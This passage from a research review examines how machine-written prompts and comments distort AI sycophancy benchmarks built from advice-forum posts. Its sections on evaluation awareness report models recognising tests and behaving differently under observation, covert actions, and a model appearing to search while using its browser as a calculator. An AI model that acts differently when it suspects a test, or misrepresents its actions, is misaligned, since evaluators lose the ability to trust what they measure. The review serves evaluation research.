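An easier test can still rank models correctly, and several synthetic tests do. Researchers usually measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Majurski and Matuszek combined questions written by five models and found a rank correlation with human-written questions of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions, but only 0.61 for open-ended ones. When a single model wrote all the questions, the multiple-choice correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.92.

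A language model had reworded most of the human-written questions in that study so that they made sense without the passage. The high correlation therefore shows that models can choose suitable content, but it is weak evidence about the effect of machine wording.

*YourBench* ranked eight models in exactly the same order as the original MMLU by average score across seven subjects, but the correlation between scores on individual subjects was only about 0.30. *D-GEN* (2025) changed less of MMLU, replacing only the wrong options with machine-written ones, and its ranking of 21 models had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original.

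Van Elburg and colleagues found that human and synthetic questions mostly identified the same search settings as best, but often ranked five language models differently, sometimes in reverse order. They suspect that the two sets of questions tested different skills and that GPT-4o's style suited some models better. With so few models, two or three swaps in the ranking are enough to produce a low correlation.

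The gap between the models' scores probably matters as well, because a bonus of a few points makes little difference when the models are 20 points apart. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude mostly agreed when ranking three weaker open models, even though they disagreed about one another.

Recent tests show little favouritism on average, but individual models can differ widely. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family. However, GLM-5.1 passed 72% of its own family's tasks and 46% of the others, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks. Removing own-family tasks hardly changed the overall ranking, though GLM-5.1 lost its lead over the third-placed model. Some of these gaps may exist only because some families wrote easier tasks than others.

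A control can also show that an apparent advantage does not come from authorship. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the author families scored 5.9 points higher overall, but their lead was no bigger on the model-written tasks than on the rest, so they were probably just better models. *BenchBench* (2026), which compares many author models with many test-takers, reports family effects that are usually modest but vary by test.

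### What applies to forum posts

A forum set with a minority of machine-written items should show much smaller effects than a fully synthetic test. In the example with three models, suppose B wrote 5% of the items and people wrote the rest. A would score 66.8% and B 61.3%, so A's lead would shrink from 6 points to 5.5. B would have to write 60% of the items to catch up. If A had led by only one point on the human items, B would have to write only 20%.

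Using questions from many models also reduces self-bias. In their maths tests, Yuan and colleagues first reduced the bias within each model's items, which left an average self-bias of 0.100. Combining several models' items lowered it to 0.022. The bias was smaller with seven author models than with three. Machine-written forum text is probably less evenly mixed because ChatGPT is widely used, so OpenAI's models might keep more of an advantage than others.

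The choice of which model writes the questions seems to matter less for the models that didn't write them. *EpiQAL* (2026) used a second model to write new questions from a sample of the same medical articles. When the model families of both question writers were excluded, the correlations between the remaining models' rankings on the old and new questions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 for the test's three parts.

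When people wrote and voted for the verdict, the test avoids the largest source of self-bias, a model-written answer key. The bias could return if a chatbot wrote the top comment and the evaluation scored answers by their similarity to it. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) scores open-ended answers by comparing them with model-written references. Including a model's own references raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models. Replacing one family's references lowered that family's scores by 0.03 to 0.05, compared with less than 0.01 in control replacements. ELEPHANT is less exposed because it marks specific behaviours in each answer instead of comparing the answer with a reference.

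Forum users don't ask a chatbot to write questions that it can answer. If someone has ChatGPT tidy up their account of a real quarrel, they still chose the content, so the small effects of rewording are the best guide to how well models will do on that post. A story the chatbot invents is more like a synthetic test item. The chatbot might make it too obvious who is in the wrong, much as some models put too much detail in their exam questions. The tested models would then match the crowd's verdict more often. Builders of evaluation sets could check this by comparing how often models agree with the crowd on posts flagged as machine-written and on unflagged posts of similar length and date.

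## Do models behave differently when the prompt is machine-written?

They probably do, but nobody has measured by how much. Small changes in wording can make a model more or less sycophantic, and chatbots change people's wording in fairly predictable ways. However, there seems to be no published experiment that compares how models respond to real advice posts and to machine-reworded versions with the same facts. Existing studies either change something besides who wrote the prompt or measure something other than how the model behaves.

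### Changing the words but not the facts

The most careful rewording experiment, *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), measured ability. It used two open models to reword questions from tests of reading, common sense and programming in the styles of 1,200 invented people, each described by a short character sketch with an added detail such as age or native language. A language model then checked that each new version still contained the information needed for the answer. The experiment tested ten models. A single model's performance varied by 15% to 80% across groups of personas, and most styles lowered scores compared with standard English.

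Truong and colleagues also had a machine reword every question in plain standard American English. A machine wrote the persona version too, so the difference in scores between the two shows the effect of style. The difference between the plain version and the original is closer to the effect of authorship. The researchers included the plain version only to check that poor rewriting didn't cause the lower scores, but a sycophancy test could use the same set of versions.

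*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which is closer in subject, tests how much models' verdicts on r/AmITheAsshole dilemmas change when the surface wording, the narrative perspective or the narrator's self-presentation is altered. It also cites earlier findings that paraphrasing can change or even reverse a moral judgment. If a verdict changed after a machine paraphrased a post, that wouldn't show that machine authorship was the cause, because a person's paraphrase might have had the same effect.

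*SyPS* (2026) varied social cues in advice questions, r/AmITheAsshole posts and assumption-laden statements, and found that sycophancy depended on how the user phrased the situation. According to the study, a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express distress or a wish for validation. If a chatbot removes such cues when it tidies up a post, models could look less sycophantic on the tidied version than they would be with the person who wrote the original.

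### Human and machine-written emotion

One small study directly compares how human-written and machine-written remarks affect sycophancy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added emotional remarks to requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems. People wrote 17 of the remarks, and GPT-4o mini used these as examples to write 415 more. GPT-4o mini answered each request with and without a remark, then picked the more positive of its two answers. A score above 0.5 means the remark usually made the answer more positive. The table gives the score for human-written remarks, then for machine-written ones.

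| Emotion | Arguments | Maths | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47, then 0.56 | 0.52, then 0.50 | 0.40, then 0.50 |
| Joy | 0.61, then 0.66 | 0.57, then 0.52 | 0.46, then 0.60 |
| Insecurity | 0.37, then 0.22 | 0.37, then 0.27 | 0.43, then 0.22 |
| Encouragement | 0.53, then 0.62 | 0.48, then 0.73 | 0.39, then 0.61 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that machine-written remarks led to more agreeable answers than human-written ones in all three domains, except when the remarks expressed insecurity. Their data show two more exceptions in maths, where human-written remarks expressing anger or joy led to more agreeable answers.

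The average over the whole table is nearly the same for human remarks (0.47) and machine-written ones (0.50). But the averages for individual emotions varied more with machine-written remarks, from 0.24 for insecurity to 0.65 for encouragement, compared with 0.39 to 0.55 for human remarks. GPT-4o mini may have exaggerated the emotions. Patel and colleagues suggest this to explain why machine-written remarks reduced the toxicity of the model's output by 1.2% to 1.9%, while human ones reduced it by about 0.1%. On factual questions, however, human remarks expressing joy or encouragement had a larger effect than machine-written ones.

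None of this is firm evidence. The study used 17 human remarks across four emotions, about four per emotion, so one odd remark could noticeably change a score. The researchers ran no significance tests, and GPT-4o mini wrote the machine remarks, answered the requests and judged the answers. The human and machine remarks also differ in content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of authorship even for this one model.

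### People and simulated users

Tests of AI agents, such as customer service bots, often use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and differed less from one another than the people did. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

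*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Agents did worse with simulated users than with people in four countries on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

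This is good evidence that it matters who writes the user's side of a conversation. But a simulated user produces the content of a message as well as its wording, so it is more like a chatbot that invents a forum post than one that corrects somebody's spelling. The agent studies also mostly measure task success, and a more cooperative customer makes most tasks easier without making the agent more honest or less prone to flattery.

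### What a chatbot does to a post

Chatbots tend to make text politer when they reword it. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people playing a game wrote emails, some of them curt and annoyed. A language model then reworded the emails to be more formal and empathetic, and changed the rudest ones most. Many of the human emails had the right message in the wrong tone, and the study suggests that a more professional tone helped reverse decisions.

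If chatbots do the same to r/AmITheAsshole posts, models might judge the posters less harshly. Machine editing would then change how a model behaves, even if the model didn't react to the fact that the text was machine-written.

A language model's edits can also change what a text means. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models edited essays that people wrote in 2021, and the edits significantly changed the essays' meaning even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. In a separate experiment, heavy use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. If a prompt tests whether models accept a user's assumption, an edit that makes the user sound neutral could remove that assumption.

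Researchers sometimes make much larger changes on purpose. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn r/AmITheAsshole posts into chatbot queries of at most 100 words. To avoid clashes with the participants' own chat histories, the researchers told GPT-4o to change romantic partners into friends, make the poster's age and gender ambiguous, and remove any sign of whether the poster felt in the right. Comparing a model's responses to the original posts and the rewrites wouldn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the rewriting also changed the length, the relationship and the poster's attitude.

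Text that has nothing to do with the quarrel can still affect a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant passages to r/AmITheAsshole scenarios. The probability GPT-4.1 gave to "not the asshole" moved by an average of 2.6 percentage points after a neutral passage and 11.9 after a negative one. A chatbot that adds a gloomy but irrelevant detail to a post might therefore change a model's verdict.

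### Recognising a test

Machine-written prompts could also affect a model's behaviour indirectly, by making it more obvious to the model that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise this "evaluation awareness". In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) distinguished test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.3. Their method classified existing safety tests as test prompts, which suggests that these tests look artificial.

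Writing style is one cue models use to judge whether a conversation is a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms, long sentences and citations, and the other in the style of an ordinary user. Models were 13% to 27% more likely to label a conversation as a test when it contained the researcher's style (almost certainly percentage points, since the paper writes a rise from 39.6% to 48.9% as "+9.3%"). In a further experiment with six models, the gap between the styles ranged from 13 to 57 points.

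GPT-5 wrote the paragraphs in both styles, so style caused the gap, not machine authorship. The models often took the ordinary-style paragraphs to be real. Five of the six models labelled between 5% and 35% of them as tests, although Kimi K2 Thinking labelled 61%. The models might have labelled human-written paragraphs as tests even less often, but the experiment didn't include any.

The models' explanations suggest why some machine-written posts could look like tests. In one comparison, the prompts that all the models labelled as tests had "textbook comprehensiveness", with every relevant consideration packed into one dense paragraph, whereas real people tend to raise one difficulty at a time. Chatbots tend to cover everything, so a post written from scratch by a chatbot may look more like a test than a rambling human post does. A post by a very organised person could also look like a test.

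Format can be an even stronger cue than style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell tests from real use. The best AUROC was 0.714, below the 0.819 that people achieved in an earlier study. On prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models dropped to chance. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had labelled almost anything in a benchmark format as a test, including prompts from real use.

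Nayan and colleagues also reworded questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight. Even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate, and different models moved in opposite directions. So a paraphrase can affect recognition, but researchers can't correct for the effect with one number.

### Human-written tests that models recognise

The highest recognition rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, depending on the category, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

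The traditional tests included AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and SWE-Bench, which uses real software problems. People wrote both, so this result isn't clear evidence against machine-written prompts. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it wrongly labelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or doing homework.

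Williams and colleagues propose a method called deployment simulation that avoids most of these signs. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers use the rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. In a test with GPT-5.2, signs of evaluation awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

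For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts. Those prompts also came from real users, but they were unrepresentative because OpenAI had selected them for causing misbehaviour before. Using real prompts didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, either. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It did this about 21 times as often as predicted, probably because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software closely enough.

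### Machine-written messages that pass as real

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real sessions in which their coworkers at the UK AI Security Institute had used the coding agent Claude Code, but simulated the setting. A model summarised each session as a task, and another model did the task again while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and the computer. When shown a replay beside a real session, most models did worse than chance at identifying the replay, and the best was right 62% of the time.

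The replays contained machine-written user messages, so machine authorship alone evidently wasn't enough for models to recognise them as tests. But user messages are only a small part of a coding session, while the post makes up nearly all of a forum item. When Souly and colleagues used the same staging for tasks that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models did recognise the tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition in open models depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

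A real beginning also helps a test look realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started tests with part of a real coding session, then let a model continue as the user. In comparisons with other real sessions, these tests looked more realistic 42% of the time, and the sessions they came from did so 43% of the time. Tests without a real beginning did much worse.

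People ask chatbots for advice in plain text every day, so an advice post should look less like a test than would a chance to sabotage research. That is only an inference, because *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that earlier rates of test recognition may not carry over to other prompts and mixtures of conversations.

There is one hint that models may associate machine-written text itself with tests. Anthropic examined which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) grew stronger during the alignment training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, these included features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that when the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model mentioned being tested much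 less and in some cases misbehaved more. But the talk gives that result for the feature for fake or suspicious content, and doesn't report the effect of suppressing the one for machine-generated text.

### Acting on the suspicion

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so in the reasoning and from acting on it. A high recognition rate is evidence only of the first. In the open models Nayan and colleagues tested, these abilities and tendencies were only weakly related, and just one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant.

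*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether models act on suspicions that they are being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that remarks about being tested had little effect on open models' answers, whether the models made the remarks unprompted or the researchers inserted them. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the FORTRESS safety test. In the experiment most relevant to deception, Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

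The effect may also be limited to certain models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether models comply with requests more or less often when they appear to be under observation. Compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

Whether awareness of being tested makes a model more or less likely to carry out harmful tasks varies by model. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of tests. With more awareness, QwQ carried out harmful tasks 56% of the time instead of 36%, perhaps because nothing seemed to be at stake. Qwen3's rate rose from 20% to 42% with less awareness.

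A model's behavior may depend on how it interprets the purpose of a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

Some apparent reactions to a test may be reactions to a warning. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models behaved well only when they thought they were being tested, the second statement shouldn't have reduced compliance.

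Most of this evidence is about harmful requests, where a model that suspects a test can guess that it should refuse. It's harder to guess what an examiner would want from a reply to an unhappy husband. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models gave in to a user's opinion more often when it came as conversational feedback than when it was part of an evaluation task. By that logic, a machine-written post that looked like a test could make models less sycophantic. Baek and colleagues suggest instead that models may be sycophantic towards researchers and produce the interesting misbehaviour that researchers seem to hope for. In that case, the same post could make a model look worse.

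### Real chats and synthetic audits can agree

The best evidence against these worries comes from a comparison of real prompts with fully synthetic ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models respond to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surroundings for the model under test. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

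That is surprising, because Petri looks for dramatic misconduct such as deceiving users or resisting oversight, while most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general level of safety that also predicts behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, in which case both methods measure general quality.

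Under either explanation, the ranking barely changed when author, topic, length and staging all changed at once. The change of author alone probably didn't have a large effect on rankings, unless the other changes happened to cancel it. However, the models came from several generations and newer ones generally did better, so the gaps between them may have been wide enough to hide a modest effect. The judge was an OpenAI model and may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using a different judge changed almost nothing, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

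Agreement on rankings also doesn't show that the scores themselves match. If machine-written prompts raised every model's sycophancy score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, but ELEPHANT's comparison between models and people would change.

Making a synthetic test more realistic can change what it finds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the simulated user in Petri revise each message until it looked more like real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the test more realistic than a real conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. But the revisions also made the requests subtler and more gradual, which played to some models' weaknesses and removed the situations in which GPT-5.5 had taken drastic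 action. So the new scores don't show how the models would have responded to the same requests in more natural wording.

### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of authorship, researchers need versions of a post that differ as little as possible except in who chose the words. They could start with advice posts written before ChatGPT's release and prepare four versions of each.

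| Version | Who chose the words | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The poster | The starting point |
| Human rewrite | Another person, without AI | With the original, to show the effect of any rewriting |
| Machine rewrite | A language model | With the human rewrite, to show the effect of machine authorship |
| Machine correction | The poster, with errors fixed by a model | With the original, to show the effect of light editing |

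Existing studies lack a human rewrite. Old Reddit posts are probably in models' training data, and any rewriting weakens the effect of memorization. Researchers who compared only the original with a machine rewrite would mistake that change for an effect of machine authorship. Comparing a human rewrite with a machine rewrite largely avoids the problem.

Both rewriters should be told to keep every fact, the narrator and the final question, and to stay within 10% of the original length. That holds topic, difficulty and length nearly constant. People who don't know who wrote which version should then check whether any fact or assumption has changed. Because tests of ability have found self-bias, several models should do the rewriting, and results for models that answer their own rewrites should be reported separately.

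Evaluators also need to record when the rewriting model refuses a request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to change selected features of 200 requests for help with misconduct. The model refused 40, and only 116 of the rewrites passed the later checks. If a model refuses to reword the most blatant requests, the remaining pairs will provide little evidence of how models treat such requests.

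Tone is harder to deal with, because machine rewrites differ from human ones partly in their politeness. If the researchers matched the tones, they would remove an effect that occurs on real forums. They could instead have readers rate the tone of every version, then report the difference in model behavior for all pairs and again for pairs with similar ratings. The second figure would show whether models respond to anything about machine wording besides its tone.

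Every post should be presented in the same way, as an ordinary user message with no other instructions. Li and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the text the same and changing only how it was presented. If the judge reads the prompt along with the response, as in ELEPHANT, a politer prompt could affect its scores even if the responses were equally sycophantic. Showing the judge the original post with every response would prevent this.

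A rough formula gives the number of posts needed. If a model's mark for validation changes between the two rewrites on a share c of n posts, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about

1.96 × √(c / n)

If the mark changes on 20% of posts, 1,000 posts give a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 7,700 posts. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so some marks will change by chance, and each model should answer every version several times.

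Finally, the researchers could ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether the post looks like part of a test. If the machine rewrites look more like tests but get the same advice, evaluation awareness is not a reason to exclude them. If the advice differs mostly on the posts that look like tests, evaluation awareness is a likely cause, and rewriting those posts more naturally should shrink the difference.

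## How far can machine-written text move a published result?

In the first version of ELEPHANT, models validated the user in 76% of their answers, while people did so in 22% of theirs. A few machine-written items could not create or hide a gap that large, but they could easily reverse a gap of two or three points. Unlike random error, the error they introduce doesn't shrink as a test gets bigger. We start with answers because forum comments often serve as the human baseline, and researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot rewords them.

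### Rewording a human comment

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had GPT-5.6 Terra reword the top human comments on ELEPHANT's YTA posts, where the crowd had found the poster at fault. They asked it to make each comment more "receptive", a psychology term for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. The model had to soften claims, restate something the poster had said, and put points positively, while keeping the verdict and the reasons.

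A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified 97.9% of the rewrites as keeping the original verdict. The rewrites scored 1.50 standard deviations higher for receptiveness than the originals. The models' own answers were on average 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human comments, so rewording made the Reddit comments about as receptive as a chatbot's answers. The receptiveness score is fairly rough, with a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings.

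Measured sycophancy rose too. Each comment could score up to four points, one each for validation, indirectness, accepting the poster's framing, and being the more positive of two comments. Isley and colleagues plot the increase without stating an average, but they report that almost every rewrite counted as validating or more positive, and that indirectness and framing rose less. In ELEPHANT, human comments on these posts validated the poster 7% of the time, so the rise in validation alone may have been as large as 90 percentage points.

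Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of style in a smaller experiment, reported in *FIGS*. They had Luna answer 50 ELEPHANT prompts in several styles, always reaching the conclusion that the facts supported, and then scored the replies with ELEPHANT's own instructions.

| Style of reply | Validation | Indirectness | Accepted framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 94% | 10% | 70% |
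| Cold | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| Direct commands | 18% | 0% | 80% |
| Optional suggestions | 52% | 100% | 84% |

A model wrote all of these replies, so the differences come from style, not authorship. A single warm sentence seems to be enough for the scorer to mark a reply as validating. Pulipaka and colleagues opened 50 other replies with such a sentence, and the scorer marked all 50 as validating, although every reply went on to give the conclusion the facts supported.

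Suppose people had asked a chatbot to make 10% of the comments on the YTA posts kinder, and those comments then validated the poster 94% of the time. The human baseline would rise from 7% to 15.7%. If the same 10% had instead been ordinary chatbot answers, which validated the poster about 57% of the time on these posts, the baseline would rise only to 12%. Human comments reworded to be kinder could therefore distort this baseline more than comments written entirely by a chatbot.

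Both experiments are close to a worst case because their instructions explicitly asked for acknowledgement or warmth, not just corrected spelling. Isley and colleagues note that their rewrites may differ from the originals in fluency as well as receptiveness.

Answers that a model writes from scratch can differ in substance too. Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to write receptive answers, then checked whether the answers blamed posters less when a story was told in the first person than when the same story was told in the third person. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference and higher scores mean more leniency towards the poster, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote a normal answer first and then reworded it, their scores hardly changed. Machine editing may therefore mostly affect a baseline's tone, while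 machine-written answers can also affect its judgments.

### A flaw in the measure

Isley and colleagues consider their result a problem with how researchers measure sycophancy. Among responses that told posters they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones also scored as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.64. This held for human comments and for every model tested. Yet receptiveness is usually good in a disagreement. In an experiment, 200 participants rated the reworded human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong preferred the rewrites slightly more strongly.

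A test that counts validating language as sycophancy may reward models for being cold. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 200 replies designed to score well on ELEPHANT. Only 2.5% counted as validating, but 56.5% failed when a judge assessed whether they responded properly to the user's feelings.

This criticism of the validation measure is convincing, but it makes a clean human baseline more important. ELEPHANT subtracts the amount of warmth that people show, so it treats only the warmth beyond that as excessive. If chatbots have reworded some of the human comments, the test subtracts too much, and a model can be warmer than people without the score showing it.

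An evaluator who suspects that commenters polished their replies with chatbots could rely more on measures of a reply's verdict, since nearly all the rewrites kept the original verdict.

### The error in a human baseline

If machines wrote a share s of the items, the measured rate is an average of two rates:

measured rate = (1 − s) × human-item rate + s × machine-item rate

Subtracting the human-item rate from both sides gives the error:

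error = s × (machine-item rate − human-item rate)

If model answers replaced 10% of the human answers in the first version of ELEPHANT, the baseline for validation would be 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 76% = 27.4%. The gap between models and people would shrink from 54 to 48.6 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other behaviours that Cheng and colleagues measured on the open-ended questions. Indirect action means suggesting ways to cope with or think about a problem instead of ways to change it.

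| Behaviour | People | Models | Baseline with 10% model answers | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | 76% | 27.4% | 54, then 48.6 points |
| Indirect language | 20% | 87% | 26.7% | 67, then 60.3 points |
| Indirect action | 17% | 53% | 20.6% | 36, then 32.4 points |
| Accepted framing | 60% | 90% | 63% | 30, then 27 points |

Each gap shrinks by 10%, assuming the machine-written answers behave like the tested models. At the 2% share that Pangram found among Reddit replies, the validation gap would still be 52.9 points. Since such contamination shrinks the gap, it can't explain why models scored as more sycophantic than people.

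Some of the answers behind the published 22% may be machine-written. If 10% of the answers were machine-written and 76% of those validated the user, the true human rate would be (22 − 7.6) / 0.9 = 16%, and the true gap would be 60 points. At the same 76% validation rate, the machine share could not exceed about 29%, because machine-written answers would then account for all of the validation in the baseline and the human rate would be zero.

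The same error matters much more for a model that behaves almost like people. Suppose a future model validates the user 25% of the time. Against a clean human baseline of 22%, it is 3 points more validating than people. If 10% of the baseline text is machine-written, the baseline rises to 27.4% and the model seems 2.4 points less validating than people. A machine share of about 5.6% would hide the difference.

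An error in a published baseline can also spread to later studies. Yang and colleagues, for example, plotted the human baselines from the ELEPHANT paper beside their own models' scores. An error in those baselines would not affect their main conclusion, which compares training stages with each other rather than with people.

Like machine text, judging errors can inflate a baseline. Isley and colleagues found that the judge sometimes marked a comment as validating the poster when it comforted someone else. One such comment said the poster's sister had a right to grieve. The researchers fixed this by telling the judge whose feelings to consider.

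### The error from machine-written prompts

The formula also works for prompts, where the two rates are a model's rates on human and machine-written posts. In the first version of ELEPHANT, models cleared the poster in 42% of 2,000 YTA posts on average. For one model with that rate, the sampling error (the typical error from testing on a limited number of posts) is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 2,000) = 1.1 percentage points

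The effect of machine-written prompts on this rate is unknown, so the following comparison assumes a change of 20 points. The shares of machine-written prompts are also assumptions.

| | ELEPHANT's YTA posts | A new set of long posts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Assumed machine share | 0.5% | 15% |
| Assumed difference on machine-written posts | 20 points | 20 points |
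| Error from machine text | 0.1 points | 3 points |
| Sampling error | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

ELEPHANT's posts probably mostly predate ChatGPT, so the error from machine text is negligible there even if machine and human posts differ greatly. In the new set, that error is nearly three times the sampling error. Collecting 10,000 posts instead of 2,000 would cut the sampling error to 0.5 points but leave the error from machine text at 3 points, so the result would look more precise without being more accurate.

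If the true difference were 5 points, the error in the new set would be 0.75 points, which the evaluator could reasonably ignore. The two errors are equal when the true difference is about 7 points.

### When a small share still matters

Machine-written items may be spread unevenly across the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues found that models allowed to answer only YTA or NTA cleared 44% of the posters the crowd had blamed, and blamed 25% of those the crowd had cleared. Suppose machines had written 10% of the NTA posts and none of the YTA posts, and these stories were so one-sided that models always agreed with the crowd. The share of cleared posters whom models blamed would fall to 22.5%, while the other figure would stay at 44%. Models would seem more biased towards the poster than they are, although machines had written only 5% of the whole set.

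The same problem can arise when machine-written answers are concentrated in one topic. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a set are about romance, and machines wrote 5% of the supposedly human answers, all of them about romance. A quarter of the romance answers would then be machine-written. With a 54-point difference in validation between machine and human answers, the human baseline would rise by 13.5 points for romance and by 2.7 points overall. A researcher might conclude that people are gentler about romantic problems than about others.

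Cheng and colleagues found more validation in answers to questions about romantic relationships. Machine-written text among the human answers probably isn't the reason, because the models showed the same pattern, and their scores don't depend on who wrote the human answers.

Machine-written text could also distort comparisons between groups of posters. In the same study, models were more lenient towards posters with husbands or boyfriends than towards those with wives or girlfriends. Most of these posts are old, so machine-written text is unlikely to explain the difference. But if somebody repeated the comparison on posts from 2026, and machine-written stories featured one kind of partner more often, the result could partly reflect how models respond to such stories.

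#### Verdicts on invented stories

A human verdict can be a response to a machine-written story. The undated blog post *can llms shape online discourse* describes a model-written story designed to get an NTA verdict. The author reports that it received 1,184 comments and over 10,000 upvotes, and that 96% of users gave the intended verdict. One person suspected AI and was downvoted. The story was removed after 11 hours under a rule about parody or satire.

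This is a single unverified anecdote, and someone who tried several stories would probably write about the one that worked. If it is accurate, people did give the verdict, but the prompt had determined it before they voted.

People seem to disagree more about real quarrels than about stories written to get a near-unanimous verdict. Even when Reddit's top comment and a model both blamed the poster, participants recruited by Isley and colleagues judged the poster *not* in the wrong 27% of the time. Someone building an evaluation set who keeps only posts with near-unanimous verdicts could therefore favour the written-to-order stories and overstate how well models handle ordinary conflicts.

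#### Close rankings

A contaminated human baseline can't change the order of the models, because Cheng and colleagues subtract the same baseline from every model's score. Machine-written prompts can change the order if they shift the models' scores by different amounts. The error in the gap between two models is s times the difference between their shifts.

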